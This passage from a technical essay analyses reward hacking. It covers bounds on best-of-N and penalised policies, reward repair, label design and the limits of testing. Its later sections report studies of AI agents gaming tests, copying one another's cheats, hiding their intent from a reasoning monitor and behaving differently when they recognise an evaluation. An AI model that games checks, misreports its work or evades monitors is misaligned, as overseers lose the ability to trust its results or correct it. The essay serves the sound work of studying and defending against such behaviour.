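| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | −0.61 | −0.60 | 2.26 |

The guarantee peaks at about 0.71 when N is 9 and turns negative before N reaches 60. At N = 100 it no longer rules out gaming, even though the correlation is far higher than real graders usually achieve.

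One might blame the proof for being loose, but the fifth column shows otherwise. It comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, who worked out the worst true reward that is compatible with a given correlation. Writing g for the score gain, they found

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

A true reward can therefore have a correlation of 0.9 with the grader's score and still leave best-of-100 worse than the base policy by 0.60 standard deviations. This true reward rises with the score for about 95% of outputs but falls steeply among the few that score highest. The last column shows how much better the results are if the grader's errors are ordinary random variation. The correlation alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

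Weak graders get almost no guarantee. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference labels among answers to the same prompt. If scores were normally distributed, the guarantee for a grader with that correlation would already be negative at N = 4, although Landesberg's judge did improve on random choice.

The bound can also serve as a training objective. It is exactly zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises it cannot have a lower true reward than the base policy, though its true reward may be no higher. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed, for every r between 0 and 1, a task in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. They also constructed, for every r, tasks in which maximising the bound yields the policy with the highest true reward.

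### Coverage and the grader's average error

A developer may also want to know a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of a better policy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied regret for methods that generate answers with a base policy and choose among them with a grader. They measure the grader's accuracy by its mean squared error, ε², on the base policy's answers to a prompt.

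They describe the better policy by its coverage coefficient, C. This is the average, over that policy's outputs, of how many times more probable it makes each output than the base policy does. If it makes all of its outputs ten times more probable, C is 10. A high coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient contains the same information as the chi-squared divergence, because χ² = C − 1. (Huang and colleagues' own χ² is half as large.)

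The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also implies that the grader's average error on the outputs of a policy with coefficient C is at most √(Cε²). The argument for best-of-N is simpler. An output can be selected only if it is among the N draws, so best-of-N makes no output more than N times as probable as it is under the base policy. The mean squared error on the selected outputs is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most √(Nε²).

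The grader that is right 99.9% of the time has an ε² of 0.001. Its average error on the winners equals the fraction of them that are exploits.

| N | Limit from √(Nε²) | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

At N = 10 the limit is ten times too high, because it has to allow for other graders with the same ε². Suppose a grader overrates a tenth of outputs by 0.1 each and scores them above all the others. Its ε² is also 0.001, but best-of-10 returns an overrated output 65% of the time, so the average error is 0.065. At N = 1,000 the limit covers the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing.

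No method can escape the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues proved that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value that the base policy allows, there is a case in which the method's regret is at least

¼ × √(Cε²).

Many true rewards are compatible with the same scores and the same ε. A method that uses only the scores must treat all these rewards alike, so it does badly on at least one of them. When ε² is 0.001, the unavoidable regret is about 0.03 if C is 16 and 0.08 if C is 100.

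For best-of-N they also proved an upper bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, and N at least of the order of C × log(1/ε²), the regret is at most a constant times

C × log(1/ε²) / N + √(Nε²).

The first term accounts for the chance that none of the N draws is as good as what the better policy would have produced, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the error on the selected draws, which increases with N. Developers therefore have to choose an intermediate N, and the best choice depends on C and ε, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

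Huang and colleagues constructed worst-case problems in which the loss from best-of-N does grow with √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors, even though a good policy with a low C exists. Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can have a regret on the order of ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all methods is on the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Best-of-N has much lower regret if, for some moderate K, the better policy makes no output more than K times as probable as the base policy does. Setting N to about K × log(1/ε) then reduces the regret to roughly √(Kε²). This condition is stricter than a low average ratio, since a single output with an enormous ratio violates it.

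### A method that tolerates more computation

In best-of-N, a larger N both widens the search and weakens the restraint on the policy. Huang and colleagues separated the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximises the average score minus a penalty of (η/2) × χ², where η sets the strength of the restraint. The solution gives each output the probability

π₀(y) × max(0, (score − c)/η),

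with c set so that the probabilities add up to one. To sample from this policy, the method draws N answers from the base policy and uses their scores to estimate c. It then goes through draws one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to (score − c), and returns the first that it accepts.

Once N is large enough for this procedure to work, the regret is at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + ηC + ε²/η.

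N does not appear in the bound, so extra computation cannot weaken the guarantee. With η = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(Cε²), which matches the lower bound apart from a constant. Performance that starts above the guaranteed level may still fall as N grows, but it cannot fall below that level. The drawback is that the ideal η depends on ε and C.

Huang and colleagues tried both methods on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. They generated 20,000 answers per problem with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and drew samples from these. The table shows the change in accuracy from the base policy, in per cent, with N = 8,192 and the best-performing η.

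| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gamed the grader and ended below the base policy, while the new method stayed slightly above it. With the two strongest models, the methods did about equally well. One explanation from the theory is that best-of-N already does well when the average and highest ratios of new to base probability are the same, as they are when answers are either right or wrong. For example, if a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, keeping only its correct answers makes each of them exactly four times as probable. Proofs or essays, whose quality comes in degrees, would be a harder test. Choosing η by its results also required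 the true answers, which a developer who relies on a grader usually lacks.

### Why a KL penalty protects less

Ordinary RLHF penalises the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the ratio itself. For small changes to the policy, the KL divergence is about half of χ², but χ² grows much faster when the policy favours outputs that are very rare under the base policy.

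Suppose the 99.9% grader gives every ordinary output a score of 0.9. A KL penalty with β = 69 then lets exploits make up half of the ideal policy's outputs, while a χ² penalty of matching strength, η = 1/69, limits them to 0.8%. This is because the KL solution raises probabilities exponentially with the score, while the χ² solution raises them only in proportion to it. However, the χ² penalty would limit those rare outputs just as much if they were brilliant answers.

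If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, limiting a policy's KL divergence from the base policy also limits how much expected true reward it can lose relative to that policy, however bad the grader is. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D allows a loss of at most √(D/2). For a divergence of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.1. But best-of-10 sampling can have a divergence of up to 1.4, for which the bound is 0.84.

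Without limits on the rewards, even a tiny KL divergence may guarantee nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed scores, where the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the base policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. If a new policy raises the share of outputs scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, the average score can rise by about 10 or more with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead raises the share scoring above a million to one in 100,000, the average again rises by about 10 or more, but the divergence is only 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

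If the extreme scores are errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward stays near the base policy's. This need not be gaming under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the policy may be no worse than before, but a developer watching the score would see a huge improvement that isn't real. Such policies can be detected by their very large χ² divergence, which is about 100,000 and 100 million in the two examples. A limit on χ² divergence works even with heavy tails, as long as ε is finite.

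Training won't necessarily find these policies, which Kwa and colleagues note are only one family among many that earn high penalised scores. They also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked light-tailed. On 30,000 random token sequences, Pythia's scores also looked light-tailed, but Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base policy and gain less than 0.03 in average score,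 so this was a poor way to game the reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and it measured the tails of the scores, which are only suggestive of the tails of the errors.

The independence assumption is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with a normally distributed true reward. The grader scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right, and its errors on middling outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The grader is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet as the required score rises, the outputs that reach it are increasingly middling ones with large positive errors, and their average true reward returns to the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this between error and true reward explains why optimising real reward models has lowered the true reward even though the scores look light-tailed.

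In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, both penalties prevented gaming. The best χ² penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across five random seeds, so the experiment is stronger evidence for staying near the base policy than for choosing χ² over KL.

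### Agents that act over many steps

When a language model gives one answer to one prompt, the changes in its output probabilities fully describe how its behavior has changed. An agent that acts many times can also change what it encounters later. Suppose a base policy leaves a safe state with 1% probability at each step and never returns, while a new policy leaves with 2% probability. The policies look almost identical at any single step, but after 50 steps the new policy has left in 64% of runs and the base policy in 39%.

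Laidlaw and colleagues used this effect to prove that penalizing the difference in action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The result covers the KL and χ² divergences and a broad family of others. Their own bound avoids the problem by applying χ² to suitably rescaled counts of how often each policy takes each action in each state.

The distinction mattered in their simulation of insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, where the proxy overvalued low cost. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step and still end with blood glucose far outside the healthy range. In thousands, the base policy's true reward was −72.6, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy. The best χ² penalty on visit counts gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true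 reward. The same distinction will apply to language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Repairing the reward

Developers can also let the policy move away from the base policy and correct the grader on the behaviour that results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes adding a learned correction to a hand-written reward. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects human comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, and refits the correction to those comparisons. The fitting procedure is biased toward lowering the reward for rejected behaviour rather than raising the reward for preferred behaviour.

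The main theorem on gaming is that if two successive rounds produce the same policy, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. People have already compared this policy's runs with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward matches all their choices. If they had judged the reference policy better, the repaired reward would also rate it higher, so the repeated policy could not be optimal under that reward.

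Unlike the χ² bounds, this guarantee doesn't limit how far apart the two policies can be, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that people compare every run of one policy with every run of the other without error, judging each run by how much its actions fall short of the best possible ones. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for the repaired reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

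Two further theorems show that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features and that the method sometimes compares other pairs of policies to explore. The experiments used a simpler version of the method, which these two theorems do not cover. With simulated preferences, it matched or beat the alternatives in four environments. In the insulin task, however, the policy eventually got worse when it was trained on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair process. The guarantee applied to the policy that people had compared, not to the one produced by further training.

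### Whether anyone can measure r, ε and C

A bound can serve as a certificate only if someone can put numbers on the quantities in it. For best-of-N, N sets an upper limit on the divergence from the base policy, so no one has to measure it. For a trained language model, developers can estimate C by sampling outputs and averaging their probability ratios, but rare outputs can dominate the average. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to an output that is ten million times more likely than under the base policy, C is about 100,000. A sample of 50 outputs has a 61% chance of missing that output, and the estimate is then about 1.

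The C in the regret bounds is even harder to know, because it depends on a better policy that nobody has identified. A certificate can do without C if it guarantees only that the learned policy performs no worse than the base policy.

For agents, researchers usually train a second network to estimate the ratios of visit counts. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the implementation by Laidlaw and colleagues trained this network too little. It underestimated the ratios, so policies still visited places the base policy never went, where the bound does not apply. Longer training reduced these visits. In two environments the network detected none, which might mean there were none or that it failed to detect them. Their error bound for such estimates shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

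Estimating r and ε requires trusted labels on the base policy's outputs. Liu, Sun and Zheng had the true rewards of their simulators but write that there is no principled way to choose r for training. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. A value chosen this way can produce a good policy, but it is not evidence that the grader has that correlation.

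Rare errors make ε hard to estimate, since a sample of 500 outputs from the 99.9% grader will more often than not contain no exploit. The estimate of ε is then zero, and so is the bound √(Nε²) for every N. A valid upper limit on ε takes many more labels. For √(Nε²) to guarantee an average error of at most 0.05 at N = 1,000, ε² must be below 0.0000025. A tester who knows only that errors lie between 0 and 1 would need about 1.2 million labelled outputs without a single error to be 95% confident of that. Counting wrong outputs directly, without squaring the errors, reduces the number to about 60,000, but it still grows in proportion to N.

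The labels must also cover answers sampled from the base policy. Developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers, and an ε measured on those answers does not determine the ε for the base policy's answers. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, studied methods that train a policy directly on such comparisons, with no separate reward model. They constructed a problem with three possible answers in which most of the data concern the best answer and very little concerns a bad one. By chance, people may prefer the bad answer in the few comparisons that include it. With a probability of at least 10%, however large the dataset, four common or theoretically motivated methods, including one with a χ² penalty, then produce a policy that is worse than the best available by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second construction, the initial policy is already the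 best available, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1. The χ² method has a guarantee when the comparisons come from the initial policy, so its failure comes from the mismatch between that policy and the data.

Random labelling mistakes lower the measured r and raise the measured ε, which makes the bounds more cautious than necessary. If the labellers share a bias with the people whose choices trained the grader, the measured r is too high and the measured ε too low, and the bound then holds only for the labellers' approval.

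## How the choice of tested policies limits a guarantee

A bound on gaming depends on which outputs developers choose to measure. Experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing measurements well, gives a guarantee for reward learning whose limits are easy to state. Similar limits apply to tests of real systems.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Developers usually generate several answers to each prompt, pick two at random and ask people which is better. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating which pairs to compare instead. The method starts from a fixed candidate set, a list of prompts with several answers to each. If the developer can collect T labels, the method allocates them so that the largest remaining uncertainty about any candidate comparison is small.

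The reward model is linear. It describes each answer by d known numbers, called features, and the true reward is a sum of these features with unknown weights. In practice, the features might come from the last layer of a language model. People's choices between two answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a label gives information only about the weights of features on which the answers differ.

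Write b for the list of feature differences in one comparison. The information matrix adds up what the labels reveal:

V = λI + Σ b bᵀ

The sum runs over the labelled comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that expresses a starting assumption that the weights are near zero. The uncertainty about any comparison b, labelled or not, is

u(b) = √(bᵀ V⁻¹ b).

The uncertainty in an estimated reward difference is small if earlier labels varied the same combination of features, and large if they did not. Liu and colleagues calculate it more exactly by multiplying each label's contribution by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a person prefers the first answer. People's choice between a superb answer and a terrible one is nearly certain in advance, so it provides little information. Scheid and colleagues can leave out p(1 − p) because they limit the size of the rewards,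 which keeps this factor between 0.1 and 0.25.

The design assigns each candidate comparison a share of the labels, chosen to make the largest u(b) as small as possible. An algorithm computes these shares by repeatedly finding the most uncertain comparison and increasing its share. The algorithm needs no labels, so the developer can compute the whole design first and send out one batch. By a classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, the best design reduces the largest u(b)² to about d/T and needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons, however large the candidate set is. Comparing two excellent answers with similar features gives little information, and a comparison with a bad answer may give more, so the chosen comparisons are often not between the best answers.

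The guarantee concerns the regret from choosing the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. Let a* be the truly best candidate and â the chosen one. The fitted weights score â at least as high as a*, so the true gap between them can be no larger than the error in the fitted model's estimate of that gap. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this error to the product of two factors. One is the overall error in the weights, which is roughly √d with high probability, and the other is u(a* − â), which is at most about √(d/T). The regret is therefore at most of the order of

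d/√T,

up to a logarithmic factor. Scheid and colleagues also proved that no other way of choosing T comparisons has a worst case that shrinks faster. Doubling the number of features means buying four times as many labels for the same regret.

The theorems establish this rate, but they give no useful number for a certificate. Regret in their model cannot exceed 2, and with ten features the upper bound drops below 2 only after about 420,000 labels. The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The bounds also require at least d² labels, where d is the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B, which would require about 17 million labels. Scheid and colleagues put usual datasets at 1,000 to 100,000 labels.

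The rate holds for the worst prompt in the candidate set, even when a policy optimises its choice among the candidates as far as possible. The same argument covers every policy that gives only candidate answers to candidate prompts, including policies that randomise. An earlier theorem showed that some imperfect graders are unhackable on a finite class of policies. This guarantee covers an infinite class, but it limits the loss instead of ruling it out.

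Outside the candidate set, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the features go beyond the tested range. If the tested answers were between 100 and 200 words long, the largest difference in length was 100 words. A 2,000-word answer is 1,900 words longer than a 100-word one. That difference is 19 times as large, so the uncertainty about the effect of length is also 19 times as large. This figure assumes the linear model still holds, which it may not, because people may like an extra 100 words of explanation but dislike an extra 1,900.

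### A feature that never varies

Suppose a reward depends on two features, correctness and length. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is the number of words above 200, divided by 100. A developer collects comparisons between right and wrong answers that are all exactly 200 words long, so the answers in each pair differ by 1 in correctness and 0 in length. After T labels, the information matrix's diagonal entries are λ + T for correctness and λ for length. The table sets λ to 1 and also shows a second design, in which half the comparisons are between equally correct answers whose lengths differ by 100 words.

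| Labels | Uncertainty about correctness, all answers the same length | Uncertainty about length, all answers the same length | Uncertainty about either, half the labels comparing lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

In the first design, uncertainty about length stays at 1, a value set entirely by the starting assumption λ. Without that assumption, it would be infinite. The second design halves the number of labels about correctness, so it needs twice as many labels in total to reach the same uncertainty about correctness.

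If every answer in the data is 200 words long, two reward functions that differ only in how they treat length fit the labels equally well. Suppose the true reward is correctness minus 0.5 for every 100 words beyond 200, because readers dislike padding, while the fitted grader adds 0.1 instead. The grader gives a wrong answer with 1,100 extra words a score of 1.1, higher than the 1 it gives a correct answer of 200 words. The wrong answer's true reward is −5.5. A linear model whose weights start at zero would keep a zero weight on length, but a neural network's scores may still depend on length as they did before it was trained on any comparisons.

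The guarantee therefore does not cover a policy that varies length. Scheid and colleagues' optimal design requires the candidate comparisons to vary every feature, and these do not vary length. The developer could drop length from the model and obtain a valid guarantee with d = 1, but only for policies whose answers are all 200 words long.

Scheid and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that no method works if prompts arrive one at a time and may differ in any way. In their example, the answers to every prompt but the last differ only in the first feature, and the answers to the last differ only in the second, so the earlier labels don't help with the last prompt. The method can get only one label for that prompt, and the label is wrong 12% of the time.

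A developer can find an unvaried feature by inspecting the information matrix, but a feature missing from the model does not appear there. If people also reward flattery and no feature represents it, u(b) may be tiny for every candidate even though the grader is badly wrong about flattering answers. The features of a neural reward model also change during training, so a design computed from the initial features may no longer be the best for the finished model.

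### Finding no exploits in 3,000 outputs

Testing by random sampling needs no features, but it can miss rare exploits. Even if 3,000 random outputs from the base policy contain no exploit, an exploit rate of 0.1% remains possible at 95% confidence. At that rate, best-of-1,000 can return an exploit 63% of the time, as in the earlier example.

For best-of-1,000 to return an exploit less than 5% of the time, the exploit rate must be below 1 − 0.95^(1/1,000), or about 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,400 labels with no exploits. For best-of-N, the number of labels is N × log(0.05)/log(1 − q), where q is the highest acceptable chance of returning an exploit.

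| N | Labels needed for a chance below 5% | Labels needed for a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 580 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 5,800 | 29,800 |
| 1,000 | 58,400 | 298,000 |
| 10,000 | 584,000 | 2,980,000 |

The calculation is cautious because it assumes that an exploit always outscores ordinary answers and that exploits are spread evenly over prompts, which is the worst pattern for a given overall exploit rate. But it requires each output to come from a separate prompt, drawn at random from those the policy will receive in use, because a thousand answers to one prompt reveal almost nothing about other prompts.

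It also requires a labeller who recognises every exploit in the sample. A labeller who misses half of them at random doubles the number of labels needed, to about 117,000 for N = 1,000. If one kind of exploit always fools the labeller, more labels will not reveal it. In a 2026 study of models cheating on cybersecurity evaluations, AISI revised its automatic monitor several times and tested it on cheating that people had identified by hand, but AISI still describes the detected rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

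A test that allows one exploit in the sample needs more labels, about 92,500, to support the same 5% limit. The tester has to choose this design beforehand, because extending a test after it fails gives a bad grader another chance to pass.

### Optimisers, caps and weaker models

Testing only one optimiser narrows the class of policies that a guarantee covers, because another optimiser can produce more exploits at the same distance from the base policy. Suppose the grader that is right 99.9% of the time gives ordinary outputs scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Best-of-145 has a KL divergence of about 4 from the base policy and returns an exploit 13.5% of the time. The ideal KL-penalised policy with the same divergence returns one 50% of the time. It achieves the highest average score possible at that divergence, partly by producing more exploits. A test of best-of-N up to a KL divergence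 of 4 therefore doesn't certify a trained policy at the same divergence.

A cap on N protects only if someone enforces it in use. If an application runs best-of-10 ten times and lets the same grader choose among the ten winners, the result is exactly best-of-100. If 0.1% of base outputs are exploits, the chance of returning one rises from 1.0% to 9.5%, even though each call stays within the cap.

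Developers may test a weaker model in place of a stronger one because it is cheaper or because the stronger one doesn't exist yet. This substitution would be easier to justify if gaming changed smoothly with capability. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI's tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, and the stronger models were not more likely to do so. AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how each was trained and aligned. Five models are too few to rule out a trend, and the cheating included looking up answers online as well as probing the evaluation software. But these results don't justify treating a weaker model's rate as an upper or lower limit for a stronger one.

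Short tests of agents have a similar weakness. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of finding an exploit at each step, it finds one in 1% of ten-step tasks and 63% of thousand-step tasks. The steps of a real task are not independent, because an agent that has found an exploit can reuse it. A long task may therefore contain many instances of gaming after the first.

### Agents tested alone

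Agents often work in teams and read one another's output. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. A test of a single agent omits these interactions.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured the difference in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade treating test inputs specially and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong value for that input. In most of the experiments, the grader was the problem's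 tests, with no learned component.

When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a file that showed each teammate's previous program and whether the tests had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the file was still empty and gave no example of cheating, 33% of team members cheated. A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such sentence. A small change in the instructions can therefore affect how often agents cheat, even when they have no teammates.

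Cheating rates differed greatly between models. With no cheat in the file, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated. One accepted cheat raised these rates to 86% and 58%, so which of the two models cheated more in a test would have depended on whether an accepted cheat was in view. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

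One experiment did use a learned grader, an AI reviewer that read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. When other agents then saw those cheats, nearly all labelled as rejected, 59 of 172 cheated. The reviewer was hard to game in the usual sense, but its rejections did not stop cheating from spreading. A certificate of the reviewer's accuracy would not have covered this effect.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' unlabelled programs. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after it started cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

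The experiments in which Vaid changed only the contents of the file are strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. They are weaker evidence of how often a first cheat would appear in real use, since Vaid planted it in most of them. The evidence is also limited because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most experiments used a single model.

In a second case, from a Google DeepMind study, nobody planted the exploit. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems with instructions not to cheat. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make the statement trivial to prove. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the method and copied it. The Next Web reports that 14% of the agents cheated and that the group soon "solved"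 all 34 remaining problems (*100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). Other agents checked suspicious proofs and warned the group, so contact between agents can also expose gaming.

Outside experiments, the effect is harder to separate from what the agents would have done anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that some agents were unlikely to find a shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. These agents may therefore have been unusually ready to copy what they found there.

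When agents share a file, a teammate's work becomes part of an agent's prompt. Testing agents alone never varies the file's contents, so more solo tests cannot show how the policy responds to changes in the file, just as testing answers of a single length cannot show the effect of length.

### Policies that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

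A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or act on the idea. Anthropic also made a measurement closer to behaviour, examining its models' internal states during automated audits and having a judge model score how far awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such a link in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.

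Other models have behaved better when they recognised a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, quotes Anthropic's observation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. If gaming follows the same pattern, a test will underestimate it. A test could also overestimate gaming, because a model that is trying to satisfy a suspected grader may game it more. Hobbhahn describes models that reason about what the grader wants and search for the file that contains the grading script.

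At the 96% rate, only about 120 of 3,000 test episodes would be free of such thoughts. If none of the 3,000 contained an exploit, the usual calculation would put the exploit rate below 0.1%, but a tester who could trust only the 120 would have to allow for a rate of up to 2.5%. Even those 120 might not resemble ordinary use, since the model could have found them unsuspicious for reasons that also made gaming unlikely.

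More realistic tests would help by making the tested prompts harder to distinguish from real ones. A developer can also compare behaviour with and without cues that suggest a test, but this comparison covers only the cues the developer thought to vary.

### Repeated fixing and retesting

When developers find an exploit, they usually fix the grader and test again. AISI warns that this process probably leaves the exploits that are harder to catch, and lists how to model the process theoretically as an open question.

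To see how this can mislead, suppose a grader has 100 exploits, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each round of testing finds 90% of the remaining easy ones and 5% of the remaining hard ones. The developers remove every exploit they find and introduce no new errors.

| Round | Exploits found | Exploits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 42.9 |

The number of exploits found falls by 94% between the first round and the third, while the number remaining after each round falls by only 18%. Nearly all of the remaining exploits are hard to detect. A policy under strong optimisation may still find them, because it can draw far more outputs than the testers and is rewarded for any high score, even if nobody recognises that something is wrong.

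Training against a detector can have a similar effect on the policy. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read agents' written reasoning and its verdict became part of the reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning, so the monitor's falling detection rate was not evidence that they were cheating less.

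Retesting also increases the chance of passing by luck. A grader with an exploit rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test on 3,000 outputs. If a developer tests 20 versions with that rate, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same 3,000 outputs is worse, because the developer has already corrected the grader on them, so the final version may pass without being any better on other outputs.

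Developers can correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the rounds. For 20 rounds to have a combined 5% chance of passing a grader that bad, each can have a 0.25% chance. Each round then needs about 6,000 new labels, for a total of about 120,000. Developers also need to choose the number of rounds in advance.

### Extending the tested class

The most direct way to address these limits is to label the optimised policy's own outputs. If a tester runs best-of-1,000 on 59 random prompts and none of the 59 winners is an exploit, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it returns an exploit at most 5% of the time. This takes 59 expert labels instead of 58,400. The policy still has to generate 59,000 outputs, and the grader has to score them to pick the winners, but this usually costs much less than expert judgement.

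Labelling the winners takes only 59 labels because it certifies one policy instead of a class. The 58,400 labels on base outputs support the 5% limit, up to a small rounding difference, for every policy that makes no output more than 1,000 times as probable as the base policy does, because coverage then limits how common exploits can become. The 59 labels apply only to the policy that produced the winners, and they can be collected only once that policy exists. If a developer changes the policy 50 times and wants one 95% guarantee for all the versions, each version needs about 135 labels, or 6,750 in total. That is still far fewer than 58,400, but the guarantee holds for all the versions only if someone labels new outputs after every change. Each label may also take longer to produce, since optimised outputs are the most likely to mislead a hurried expert.

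Developers can also use the new labels to correct the grader. But further training on the corrected grader produces another policy, whose outputs may have different errors. A transport test checks whether a correction fitted on one policy's outputs still holds on another's.

Adaptive designs choose new comparisons based on earlier answers. Liu and colleagues describe methods that label the comparison the current model is most uncertain about, or the one expected to provide the most information. Scheid and colleagues suggest doing this in batches, since waiting for a person's answer before choosing each new pair is impractical. With a batch size of one, the method adapts after every label, and with a single batch of T, it is the same as their original design. Smaller batches make better use of the labels but require more rounds of waiting and refitting.

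Some adaptive methods also choose the annotator. In the usual model, a person's consistency multiplies the difference in reward inside the Bradley–Terry formula. When the two rewards are close, a label from someone twice as consistent carries about four times as much information. Selecting consistent annotators therefore reduces the number of labels needed, but it can also bias the ground truth toward values or mistakes that those annotators share and others do not.

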